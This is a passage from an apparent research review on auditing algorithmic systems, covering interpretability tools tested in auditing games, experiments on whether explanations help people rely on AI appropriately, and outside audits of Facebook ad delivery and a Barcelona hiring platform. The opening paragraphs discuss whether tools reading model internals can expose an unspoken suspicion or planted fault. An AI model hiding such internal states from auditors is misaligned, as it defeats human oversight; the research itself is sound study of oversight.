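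That defence is reasonable but not conclusive. An unspoken suspicion is more like the secret word than the renamed parameters, because it appears nowhere in the conversation. A tool that reads the model's internal activity might reveal a suspicion the auditor didn't know about. It would not establish whether the suspicion caused the good behaviour, and the evidence from Karvonen and colleagues on that question is discouraging.

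All four researchers who ran this test had helped develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on the natural-language autoencoder, so they had good reason to want the tools to succeed. They offer several explanations for the failure. The model's internal activity may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would have to study its parameters or its circuits, the connected parts that carry out a computation. Alternatively, the information may be there but current tools fail to extract it, or the predictors may have used the tools badly. Only the first explanation would mean a lasting limit on tools of this kind.

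Another defence is that the tools are meant for suggesting ideas, not for deciding between them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the natural-language autoencoder, defend it this way with four examples. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. Karvonen and colleagues described the four behaviours, but not their causes, to two older Claude models. In every case, the models' first three guesses included the right cause at least 60% of the time. If a language model can guess the cause from a description, the tool's suggestion adds little, and the harder job is finding out which guess is correct.

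However, there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made the guessing easier. Karvonen and colleagues also accept that a tool can help generate ideas when an auditor has no odd behaviour to start from, such as when scanning thousands of conversations or looking for a planted fault.

Some developers had already moved towards judging tools by results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why an interpretability team at Google DeepMind had given up on reverse-engineering whole models and would instead test methods on measurable tasks connected to safety. One of Nanda's examples was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell it was being evaluated, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. By that standard, the three tools failed one relevant task and may yet succeed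 at others. A read-only test also leaves out steering, although honesty steering did more harm than any other tool in the auditing games. A fairer comparison might give two auditors the same number of experiments, allow only one to alter the model's internals, and see which better predicts cases that neither has tried.

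## Experiments on whether explanations help people

Few papers on explainable AI report testing explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract with terms suggesting that people had evaluated the method, such as "user test" or "human feedback". The researchers read those 253 papers and found that 128 reported a study with people, or 0.7% of the total.

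The true share is probably higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and it left out common terms such as "user study" and "participants". It would miss the experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), because the abstract calls them "user studies". Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five tested the method on users. But not all of the 128 studies were informative. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many asked little more than whether participants found the system explainable.

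### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, people first decide alone, then with an AI's advice, and then with the advice and an explanation. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) took 108 people through all three steps for each of 20 questions about planning meals with diabetes. Everyone sees the explanation last in this design, so an improvement could come from having another look at the question. Many researchers instead randomly assign people to see the advice with or without an explanation.

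Researchers then measure how accurate the final decisions are, how often people follow wrong advice (overreliance) and how often they reject correct advice (underreliance). The decision people make alone matters because someone who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer without it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants started with the right answer in 203 cases where the AI was wrong, and abandoned it in 94 of those cases.

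Explanations can make people agree with an AI more often without making their judgments more accurate. Suppose recruiters judge 100 past applicants whose suitability the employer already knows, and the screening system is right about 60 of them.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters follow right advice (60 cases) | 48 | 54 |
| Recruiters follow wrong advice (40 cases) | 16 | 22 |
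| Total agreement with the system | 64 | 76 |
| Correct final decisions | 72 | 72 |

With explanations, the recruiters make six more correct decisions by accepting more good advice, and six fewer by accepting more bad advice.

Explanations would look more useful with a more accurate system. If the system were right about 80 applicants and the recruiters followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, explanations would raise their correct decisions from 76 to 81. The increase would come from agreeing more often with a system that is usually right, not from getting better at telling good advice from bad. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore make explanations seem more useful than they are.

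### What the experiments found

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 people. Every participant used a model that made the same predictions, but only some could see how it worked, and the number of input features varied. People who could see how a model with few features worked were better at predicting its output. They were no more likely to follow its predictions when doing so would have helped them, and people who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

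Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, which avoided the problem with very accurate systems. On three datasets, people and the AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Later studies compared styles of explanation. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs with help from an AI that was right about seven of them. One group saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw similar photographs from the training data, a feature attribution that highlighted parts of the photograph, or both.

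No style of explanation clearly beat advice alone. Accuracy rose by 7.2 percentage points between the first and final decisions with advice alone, 4.1 with feature attributions, 7.3 with similar photographs and 5.5 with both. People who saw similar photographs, with or without feature attributions, tended to give up correct answers more readily. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, people with advice alone kept their answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 79.3% for those who saw similar photographs and 72.7% for those who saw both. These averages are imprecise because each participant received wrong advice on only five photographs.

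Language models usually justify their answers without being asked, but their stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and half of the answers were wrong. The overall accuracy in the table is the average for right and wrong answers.

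| What Theta provided | People agreed when Theta was right | People agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although people opened them only about a quarter of the time. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

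### When checking is easy

Sources may have helped because they gave people a quick way to check the answer. Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. In five studies, they had people look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, and varied how much effort checking the AI took and how much people gained from it. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people engaged with explanations more often when a correct answer earned them more.

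Some of Theta's explanations made its mistakes easy to spot. For example, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People accepted those three answers less often than wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation.

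An explanation can be easy to read but not help people check the decision. A recruiter who learns that an employment gap lowered an applicant's score by nine points understands the score better but still doesn't know whether the applicant would do the job well. A link to the applicant's training certificate might be more useful, because the recruiter could compare it with what the system had recorded.

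Whether an explanation helps may also depend on how much someone already trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had lay people answer science questions and doctors diagnose invented patients. Each person worked through 30 problems, learned the right answer after each one and then rated their trust in the AI out of ten. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct ones when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

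The researchers then showed a supporting explanation only when trust was below five. When people with low trust had initially disagreed with the AI, this reduced underreliance by 13 to 31% and improved accuracy by 10 to 19%, compared with giving no explanations. Showing explanations every time did not bring similar gains, and it made the doctors less accurate. Giving reasons why the AI might be wrong helped when trust was above eight.

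These results are promising, but each group had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people. When people saw a supporting explanation, they also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the pause may have contributed to the benefit. In a separate test, a ten-second pause without an explanation reduced overreliance among people with high trust. The method would also be hard to use at work, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer people's trust from their behaviour and had to ask about it after every problem.

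### Results across many studies

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between set options. People with AI advice and an explanation did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations, so an average person with both would do better than about 70% of people with neither. Most of this benefit came from the advice, since explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations compared with advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). With an effect of that size, an average person given an explanation would do better than about 54% of people who had only the advice.

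Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by looking for flaws in areas such as how researchers assigned participants to groups and which results they reported. The benefit of adding explanations was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it was not statistically significant. Feature attributions did slightly better than similar examples or counterfactual explanations, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

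In a larger analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers on people working with generative AI and combine their results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the improvement was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation. This does not contradict Haag's result, because the researchers compared people who had AI with people who had none. The studies with explanations may also have used better models or more suitable tasks, and the researchers call their analysis of explanations exploratory.

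Their analysis also raises the question of whether people should make the final decision. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In 2024, the same researchers had found a gap of 0.23, mostly with older kinds of AI. These are averages over very different tasks, and a person may still have to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons.

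### Trust, satisfaction, understanding and reliance

Some studies call explanations successful because they increase people's trust in the system. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies. More trust is useful if people had been rejecting the system's good advice, but harmful if they had been accepting its bad advice.

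Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and distinguished trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is what someone does with its advice. A person can distrust a system and still have to use it. Reliance is appropriate when the person can tell right advice from wrong and acts accordingly.

Researchers disagree on how to measure appropriate reliance. Ten of the 22 studies looked only at whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. By that standard, a recruiter who accepts right advice is relying on the AI appropriately, even if they had already reached the same decision before seeing the advice. Another ten used a newer approach that considers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right. They measured how often people switched to the AI's right answer and how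 often they kept their own right answer. The remaining two examined whether the AI's influence led people to better or worse decisions.

Satisfaction can be even more misleading. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well Theta justified its answers. Adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 when Theta was right, and from 2.81 to 5.51 when it was wrong. A company that tested its chatbot by asking users whether they liked the explanations would learn almost nothing about whether users could spot its mistakes.

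People may also misjudge how well they understand a system. In *Information That Matters* (2024), participants rated their own understanding of an automated decision system highly. Even before receiving any explanations, only four of the 24 said they did not understand it well. But the amount of detail they could give about the system varied considerably.

Asking people to predict what a system will do tests their understanding more directly, but it does not measure reliance either, because a person can know what a system will say without knowing whether it is right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were better at predicting what a clear, simple model would do but no better at deciding when to follow it. Casolin and colleagues also asked participants to predict an AI's answers, using new photographs. Explanations that included similar photographs seemed to help, but the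 same kinds of explanation were associated with more reliance on the AI's wrong advice.

### From crowdworkers to judges and auditors

Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review tested lay people or crowdworkers, who do short tasks online for pay. Seven used a simulated AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that participants typically had one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. In the median study, they did 30 tasks. Such experiments can show how people first react to an explanation, but not whether, for example, a recruiter learns over several months which explanations to ignore.

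The rewards are also small. Casolin and colleagues paid crowdworkers five US cents for each correct final answer, which gave them little reason to check carefully. If Vasconcelos and Jörke are right, a judge with more at stake might use explanations better. But a recruiter with 2,000 applications to read might have even less time for each decision than a crowdworker.

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight sitting US state judges to think aloud while using a risk score to make pretrial decisions. The judges also saw counterfactual explanations of the score, which did not change their decisions. Eight judges are too few to generalize from, and keeping a sound decision after reading an explanation is not a mistake. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that counterfactual explanations are as useful to judges as their designers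 hope.

Auditors want to know whether a system has a fault across many cases, and they may have weeks to run their own tests and request records. Experiments with crowdworkers suggest that auditors should be wary of plausible explanations, but they provide little evidence about whether auditors would find the fault. Auditing games with human teams are more like real audits, although they have involved very few people.

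### Contesting a decision

A rejected applicant has to work out whether the decision was wrong and whether to challenge it, rather than whether to follow advice. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) thought explanations would help with this. One called the explanation the foundation of an appeal, and another said it might show there was no reason to appeal. These opinions don't show what people actually do with an explanation.

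Some experiments have studied how explanations affect people's feelings about a decision. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on how different styles of explanation affect people's sense of justice and concluded that there may be no best style. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) objects that most research on explanations and perceived fairness ignores people's right to contest the decision. An explanation could make a mistaken rejection seem fair and so discourage a justified appeal.

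*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that a company could even design explanations to have that effect. Kim and colleagues' results suggest how it might happen unintentionally. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave only an answer, compared with 27.6% if it also gave an explanation. The participants were answering trivia questions and had no decision to appeal, but a drop in complaints would not prove that a company's decisions had improved.

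The content of the explanation matters too. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. Suppose the employer tells the applicant that she would have passed with a gap of six months instead of eighteen. She can point out the error if her gap was six months. Otherwise, she knows what would have changed the result but not whether the employer had a good reason to penalise the gap. Yurrita therefore argues that people also need to know why an organisation built and adopted the system. *Conceptualising Contestability* adds that counterfactual explanations probably don't contain enough information for a court case, even though they resemble what the EU Court of Justice suggested might satisfy the right to an explanation.

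A direct experiment could give people a mix of correct and mistaken decisions about themselves and explain the decisions to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Researchers would then record which decisions people challenged and whether an independent reviewer overturned them. Counting challenges alone would not be enough, because explanations might also lead people to dispute correct decisions.

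## Audits of deployed systems by outsiders

An applicant who contests a rejection knows about only one decision, but finding out whether a system treats a whole group worse requires many. Outside auditors usually have to collect these decisions without the company's help, so they tend to study systems that anyone can use, such as search engines, recommendation feeds and advertising platforms.

### How outsiders collect evidence

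The simplest method is to collect a system's outputs without a user profile. A researcher might send 200 queries to a search engine from a browser with no history and save the results. These show what the system returns by default and how that varies between queries, languages or dates. They show much less about what any particular person sees, because a personalised system also uses that person's past behaviour. Even with no history, the results are not completely neutral, because search engines adjust them to the computer's location.

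Researchers can study personalisation with sock puppets, which are programs that simulate users. If two sock puppets differ only in their stated sex and repeatedly see different things, the stated sex caused the difference. Using this method, Datta and colleagues found in 2015 that Google accounts labelled female received fewer ads for highly paid jobs. But Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, point out that the experiment could not establish why. Google's algorithm might have favoured men, or other advertisers might have outbid the employers to reach women. Sock puppets may also behave differently from real users, and most platforms prohibit experimental accounts.

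A third method is to ask real users to donate data. Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, argue that personalised services are so private that people cannot know what their neighbours see. They built a plugin called Robin that records the personalised media its users encounter, but only on an approved list of websites, to protect their privacy. Unlike the other two methods, donated data can show what real people saw. It is weaker evidence of causes, because a man and a woman who volunteer will differ in many ways besides sex. Volunteers may also not be typical of users in general.

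Finally, researchers can repurpose a platform's tools, most often by buying matched advertisements and comparing who sees them. This lets them experiment on real users without fake accounts. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) calls the method a "carrier puppet" because its effects can carry over to the platform's real users. Researchers who buy job ads therefore usually link them to genuine vacancies.

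### Matched ads on Facebook

Advertisers on Facebook choose who may see an ad (targeting), but Facebook decides which of those people see it (delivery). Whenever it has space to show someone an ad, it holds an auction. The highest bidder does not always win, because Facebook also considers how likely people are to respond to the ad and how relevant it expects this user to find it.

By 2019 journalists had shown that advertisers could use targeting to exclude people by race. When the US housing department sued Facebook over discrimination, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that ad delivery played a part. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) provided such evidence in *Discrimination through optimization*. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads. To compare ads with different content, they ran them at the same time with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy.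 The ads therefore faced the same competition from other advertisers and the same mix of people online, so neither could explain a difference in who saw them.

Facebook reported viewers' sex and location but not their race. To infer viewers' race, Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records, which include it. They built an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's location indicated their race. The method was imperfect because about 10% of viewers were outside the chosen areas.

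Researchers advertised eleven kinds of job. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Black users made up 51% of the audience for some housing ads and over 72% for others, although the targeting was identical.

Part of the skew came from Facebook's automatic analysis of the pictures. Ali and colleagues took photographs they expected to appeal mainly to men or mainly to women and made them almost completely transparent, so that users saw a white square. When they targeted all US adults, the invisible "male" pictures reached a noticeably higher share of men than the invisible "female" ones. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have sorted the ads before anyone clicked.

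An ad's daily budget also affected who saw it. When the researchers ran one ad with different budgets, men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. A likely reason is that other advertisers bid more for women, so a low-budget ad loses those auctions. An employer with little to spend could therefore reach mostly men without intending to.

### Why the auditors had to control for qualifications

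US law on job discrimination lets employers favour people with the qualifications a job requires, so Facebook could have argued that it showed the lumber ads to men because more men in the audience had relevant experience. Ali and colleagues' experiment could not rule out this explanation.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann dealt with the problem by comparing ads for jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but about 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. An algorithm that uses only qualifications should show the two ads to about the same share of women, while one that has learned who usually does each job should show the Instacart ad to a larger share of women. The researchers made similar pairs for software engineers (Nvidia and Netflix) and sales staff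 (a car dealership and a jeweller), and ran each pair on three audiences on both Facebook and LinkedIn.

On Facebook, all nine trials had a statistically significant skew in the direction of the existing workforce. On LinkedIn, only one trial had a significant skew. It was barely significant, and the researchers report that it ran opposite to the direction they expected. With nine tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 37%, so that result is weak evidence of a real skew.

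The LinkedIn trials were small, however, and do not prove that its ad delivery is neutral. In one trial, LinkedIn withheld the location of over 40% of the views, because it hides places where very few people saw an ad. Women accounted for 49% of the remaining views of the Domino's ad and 54% of those of the Instacart ad. That gap is in the expected direction, but with only 900 remaining views it could easily be chance.

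The researchers also tested whether advertisers were responsible for the skew. Their first ads asked the platform to find people likely to apply. When they instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the skew shrank but remained significant in at least two of three trials for each kind of job. The advertiser's choice of goal seems to have increased the skew but not to have been its only cause.

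This design controls for qualifications but not for interest. Facebook might have predicted correctly that women were more likely to click on the Instacart ad. That would help explain the skew, but the skew still wouldn't reflect who can do the job. It is less clear whether it would be lawful, partly because US courts had not settled whether the employment law covers advertising platforms.

In 2024 Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, extended the work to education and race.

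### The settlement with Meta, and a test of the remedy

In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a US government lawsuit alleging that its housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, according to the Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. ProPublica reported that Meta would also apply the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. The Department of Justice said court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026.

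The system compares the people who have seen an ad with the people who could have seen it. Suppose women make up 50% of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads each person normally sees, but account for 60% of an ad's views. Women are overrepresented by ten points and men underrepresented by ten. The "variance" is half the sum of these two gaps, or 10%. This is the share of views that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users to reduce the variance.

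Meta had to keep the racial variance at or below 10% for 80.1% of housing ads with at least 300 views. Guidehouse, the reviewer that Meta proposed and paid, calculated that 81.3% met this limit in one reporting period. Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and ran no test ads.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, compared ad delivery with and without Meta's mitigation system. They bought each ad twice and declared one copy as a housing ad, which turns the system on. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things, such as golf and a hair product. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

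That result is partly a product of the method. Outsiders cannot see the make-up of the eligible audience, so Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average across the ads that had the system turned on, and those ads will tend to be close to their own average. The hair product ad, which the researchers expected to reach mostly Black women, provides firmer evidence. Black users made up 60–65% of its audience without the system and 43–44% with it, and this comparison does not depend on the estimate.

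With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person cost the advertiser 12.0% more to reach. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, it reached fewer people in both of the groups being compared. The two copies of each ad went to separate audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so some of the difference could come from other advertisers.

When the researchers declared the same ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its audience was Black, much closer to the result with no system. They tested only one ad, on three audiences, but the result suggests that Meta's voluntary extension was weaker than the court-supervised version. Guidehouse's reports could not have revealed this because they covered housing ads.

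Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The target counts views, not people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. The target also gives every ad equal weight, however many views it gets. For race, it allowed Meta to leave out 19% of ads. Using public data on political ads as a stand-in, they calculated that leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 79% of all views. They did not find that Meta had done this.

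The campaign group Global Witness ran its own job ads on Facebook in the Netherlands, France and four other countries. Facebook showed the ads for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Women's rights groups took the findings to national equality bodies. MediaLaws reports that the Dutch body found in February 2025 that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender. France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion in October and gave Meta three months to act, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Meta rejected the French ruling, Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

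### What researchers have audited

Facebook's ad system is among the most studied. Of the 62 audits Bandy reviewed, 25 examined search and 12 examined advertising. Most looked for distortion (29 audits), such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets, or discrimination (21).

Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, updated the review with 176 peer-reviewed studies published by the end of 2024. Of these, 67 examined Google Search and 31 YouTube, compared with 13 for Facebook and five for TikTok. The most common method was collecting outputs without a user profile (87 studies), followed by simulated users (48) and data from real people (32). All ten studies that repurposed a platform's tools examined advertising. Only one study examined code, which came from open-source news apps.

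The United States featured in 100 of the studies, and Germany, the next most common country, in 24. Of the studies, 75.4% used English, five used Chinese, and none focused on Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers. The same algorithm has different material to choose from in each language, so a search engine that handles English health queries well could still return poor results in Hindi.

Some of these figures reflect how Urman and colleagues chose studies. They included only systems that the public can use directly, which excludes most hiring software and the COMPAS risk scores, and favours search engines. This rule also helps explain why code audits are so rare, since the large platforms keep their code secret. A study counted towards a country if it merely used an internet address there that might have affected the results, so not all of the 100 were about American society.

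Both reviews searched an academic database with English terms. Urman and colleagues tried six other languages and found no further audits that reported data, so searching in English probably caused little of the skew towards English. The restriction to peer-reviewed papers probably matters more, because it excludes audits by journalists and campaigners. Global Witness's tests in India and South Africa would be excluded, for example, although the group's work led to two official findings against Meta.

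Only 13 of the 176 studies covered generative AI, but Urman and colleagues think their search terms missed some, because people who test chatbots often call the work evaluation instead of auditing. One large evaluation is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31%, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. News organisations compete with chatbots for readers, which is a reason to check the standards they applied, though not to dismiss the errors they found.

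### Following applicants through a whole hiring process

Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered* (August 2026) audits the whole process by which Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, refers candidates to employers. The agency's analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, then choose whom to put forward. The agency cooperated and supplied about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. TalentClue did not disclose how its matching works, so the auditor was still an outsider to the vendor.

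Overall, men and women did about equally well. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which gives an impact ratio of roughly 0.93. The shortlists looked less equal when Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies by pay and hours.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
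| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women therefore fared worst in full-time and better-paid jobs. The agency also matched women with vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than for men, and the minimum was lower for women within 15 of 20 sectors.

Galdón-Clavell is only partly right to argue that an audit of the model alone would have missed these disparities. Anyone testing TalentClue's search results could also have separated them by salary, and the reassuring hiring figure already includes the decisions of analysts and employers. The audit never tested the matching model, so nobody knows what a test of it would have found.

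Other findings do depend on following candidates from start to finish. Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the records, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. A test of how the model ranks candidates would miss people who never reach the model. Older people may not have registered, analysts and employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of the shortlist. That drop happened after the search, when analysts were choosing from the results, so an even-handed search engine would not have prevented it.

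The audit also found that little could be checked. Analysts kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for excluding candidates. TalentClue lets them filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency does not know how often they did so.

The evidence has gaps that the Facebook experiments were designed to avoid. The records don't include skills or experience, so differences in qualifications could explain some of the disparities. About 24% of the records don't give the candidate's sex. The agency does not systematically learn what employers decide, so the equal hiring rates are less certain than they look. Men's overall shortlisting rate, 11.89%, is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the salary figures presumably leave out many vacancies. The same person can appear in many records, which standard significance tests treat as separate people.

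### How long a result lasts

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates in Barcelona fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an accurate audit from 2017 could have misled someone reading it in 2022. Galdón-Clavell cannot say whether the agency became fairer, because shortlisting rates roughly halved for everyone over the same period, and lower rates limit how large the gap can be.

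Platforms can change faster than outsiders can audit them. When Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures on two running ads, the mix of men and women who saw them reversed within an hour. Meta could alter its delivery system overnight, and an outsider would learn of it only by buying more ads. The 2021 comparison of Facebook and LinkedIn took several months and cost nearly $5,000, which discourages people from repeating such audits regularly.

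The main strength of the research on Facebook's ads is nevertheless that its findings have been repeated. Imana and colleagues found skew using a different study design, and the German group AlgorithmWatch found it with European users. Most platforms have not been audited as repeatedly. LinkedIn, Instagram and Booking.com each appear in only one or two of the 176 studies that Urman and colleagues reviewed, so a single unusual result could largely determine what people believe about them.

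### Access to platform data

Even a well-replicated experiment of this kind shows only how a platform treats the researchers' own ads. Ali and colleagues say they cannot tell how Facebook delivers housing or job ads in general. To find out, they would need the platform's records, and companies decide what to release. The method for measuring race also relied on North Carolina publishing voters' race, so auditors in most countries could not copy it.

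The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two legal routes to data from very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. One covers public data, such as posts and the number of people who viewed them. The other covers internal data and opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. For internal data, researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include effects on fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

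With this access, a researcher could in principle study who saw each job ad on Facebook in a given month, not just the ads they had paid for. The platform would still supply the data, so test ads would remain useful for checking it.

Platforms have not always complied with the older, simpler duty to share public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this data too hard for researchers to get. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Neither route helps with most hiring software. TalentClue and the vendor in the screening example are not very large platforms, so auditors still have to ask them for data.

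## Audits that depend on the audited company's consent

A vendor that agrees to an audit can give the auditor its code, its records and time with its staff, none of which an outsider can count on. In return, the vendor usually gets some say over what the auditor sees, which questions the audit covers, who pays and what the public can read. Most evidence about these audits comes from case reports, often written by people who took part. A company that expects a bad result can refuse an audit, so the published cases can't be used to estimate how common faults are.

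### A procedure for in-house auditors

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, nearly all of them then at Google, describes how a company can audit a product before releasing it. In-house auditors first compare the planned use with the company's stated principles and list the harms that use might cause. They then work out who built the system and whom it will affect, interview the team, and rank the ways the system could fail by likelihood and severity, a technique from safety engineering. Next they collect documents such as datasheets and model cards, treating any missing document as a warning sign. They test the system, partly with inputs chosen to make it fail. Finally they weigh the results against the risks identified earlier and write a plan for fixing the problems, which may include abandoning the product.

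The paper proposes an audit procedure and illustrates it with invented cases, including a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. It contains no evidence about how often such audits find faults or stop a release.

An in-house auditor could in principle see everything, but the company pays the auditor, supplies the principles used as the standard and decides whether anyone outside reads the report. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that this arrangement tends to favour the concerns of regulators and customers over those of the people a system affects. A company that makes policing software, for example, will naturally consider the police who buy it before the people in the neighbourhoods they patrol. In-house auditors may also prefer problems that are easy to measure. Critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring company HireVue of concentrating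 on fairness statistics while neglecting harder questions, such as whether a product works.

### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics sold computer games that measure traits such as attention and appetite for risk. For each client, it built a model from the results of the client's successful employees and used it to screen applicants. Before releasing a model, it checked the pass rates of different groups against the four-fifths rule and adjusted the model if necessary.

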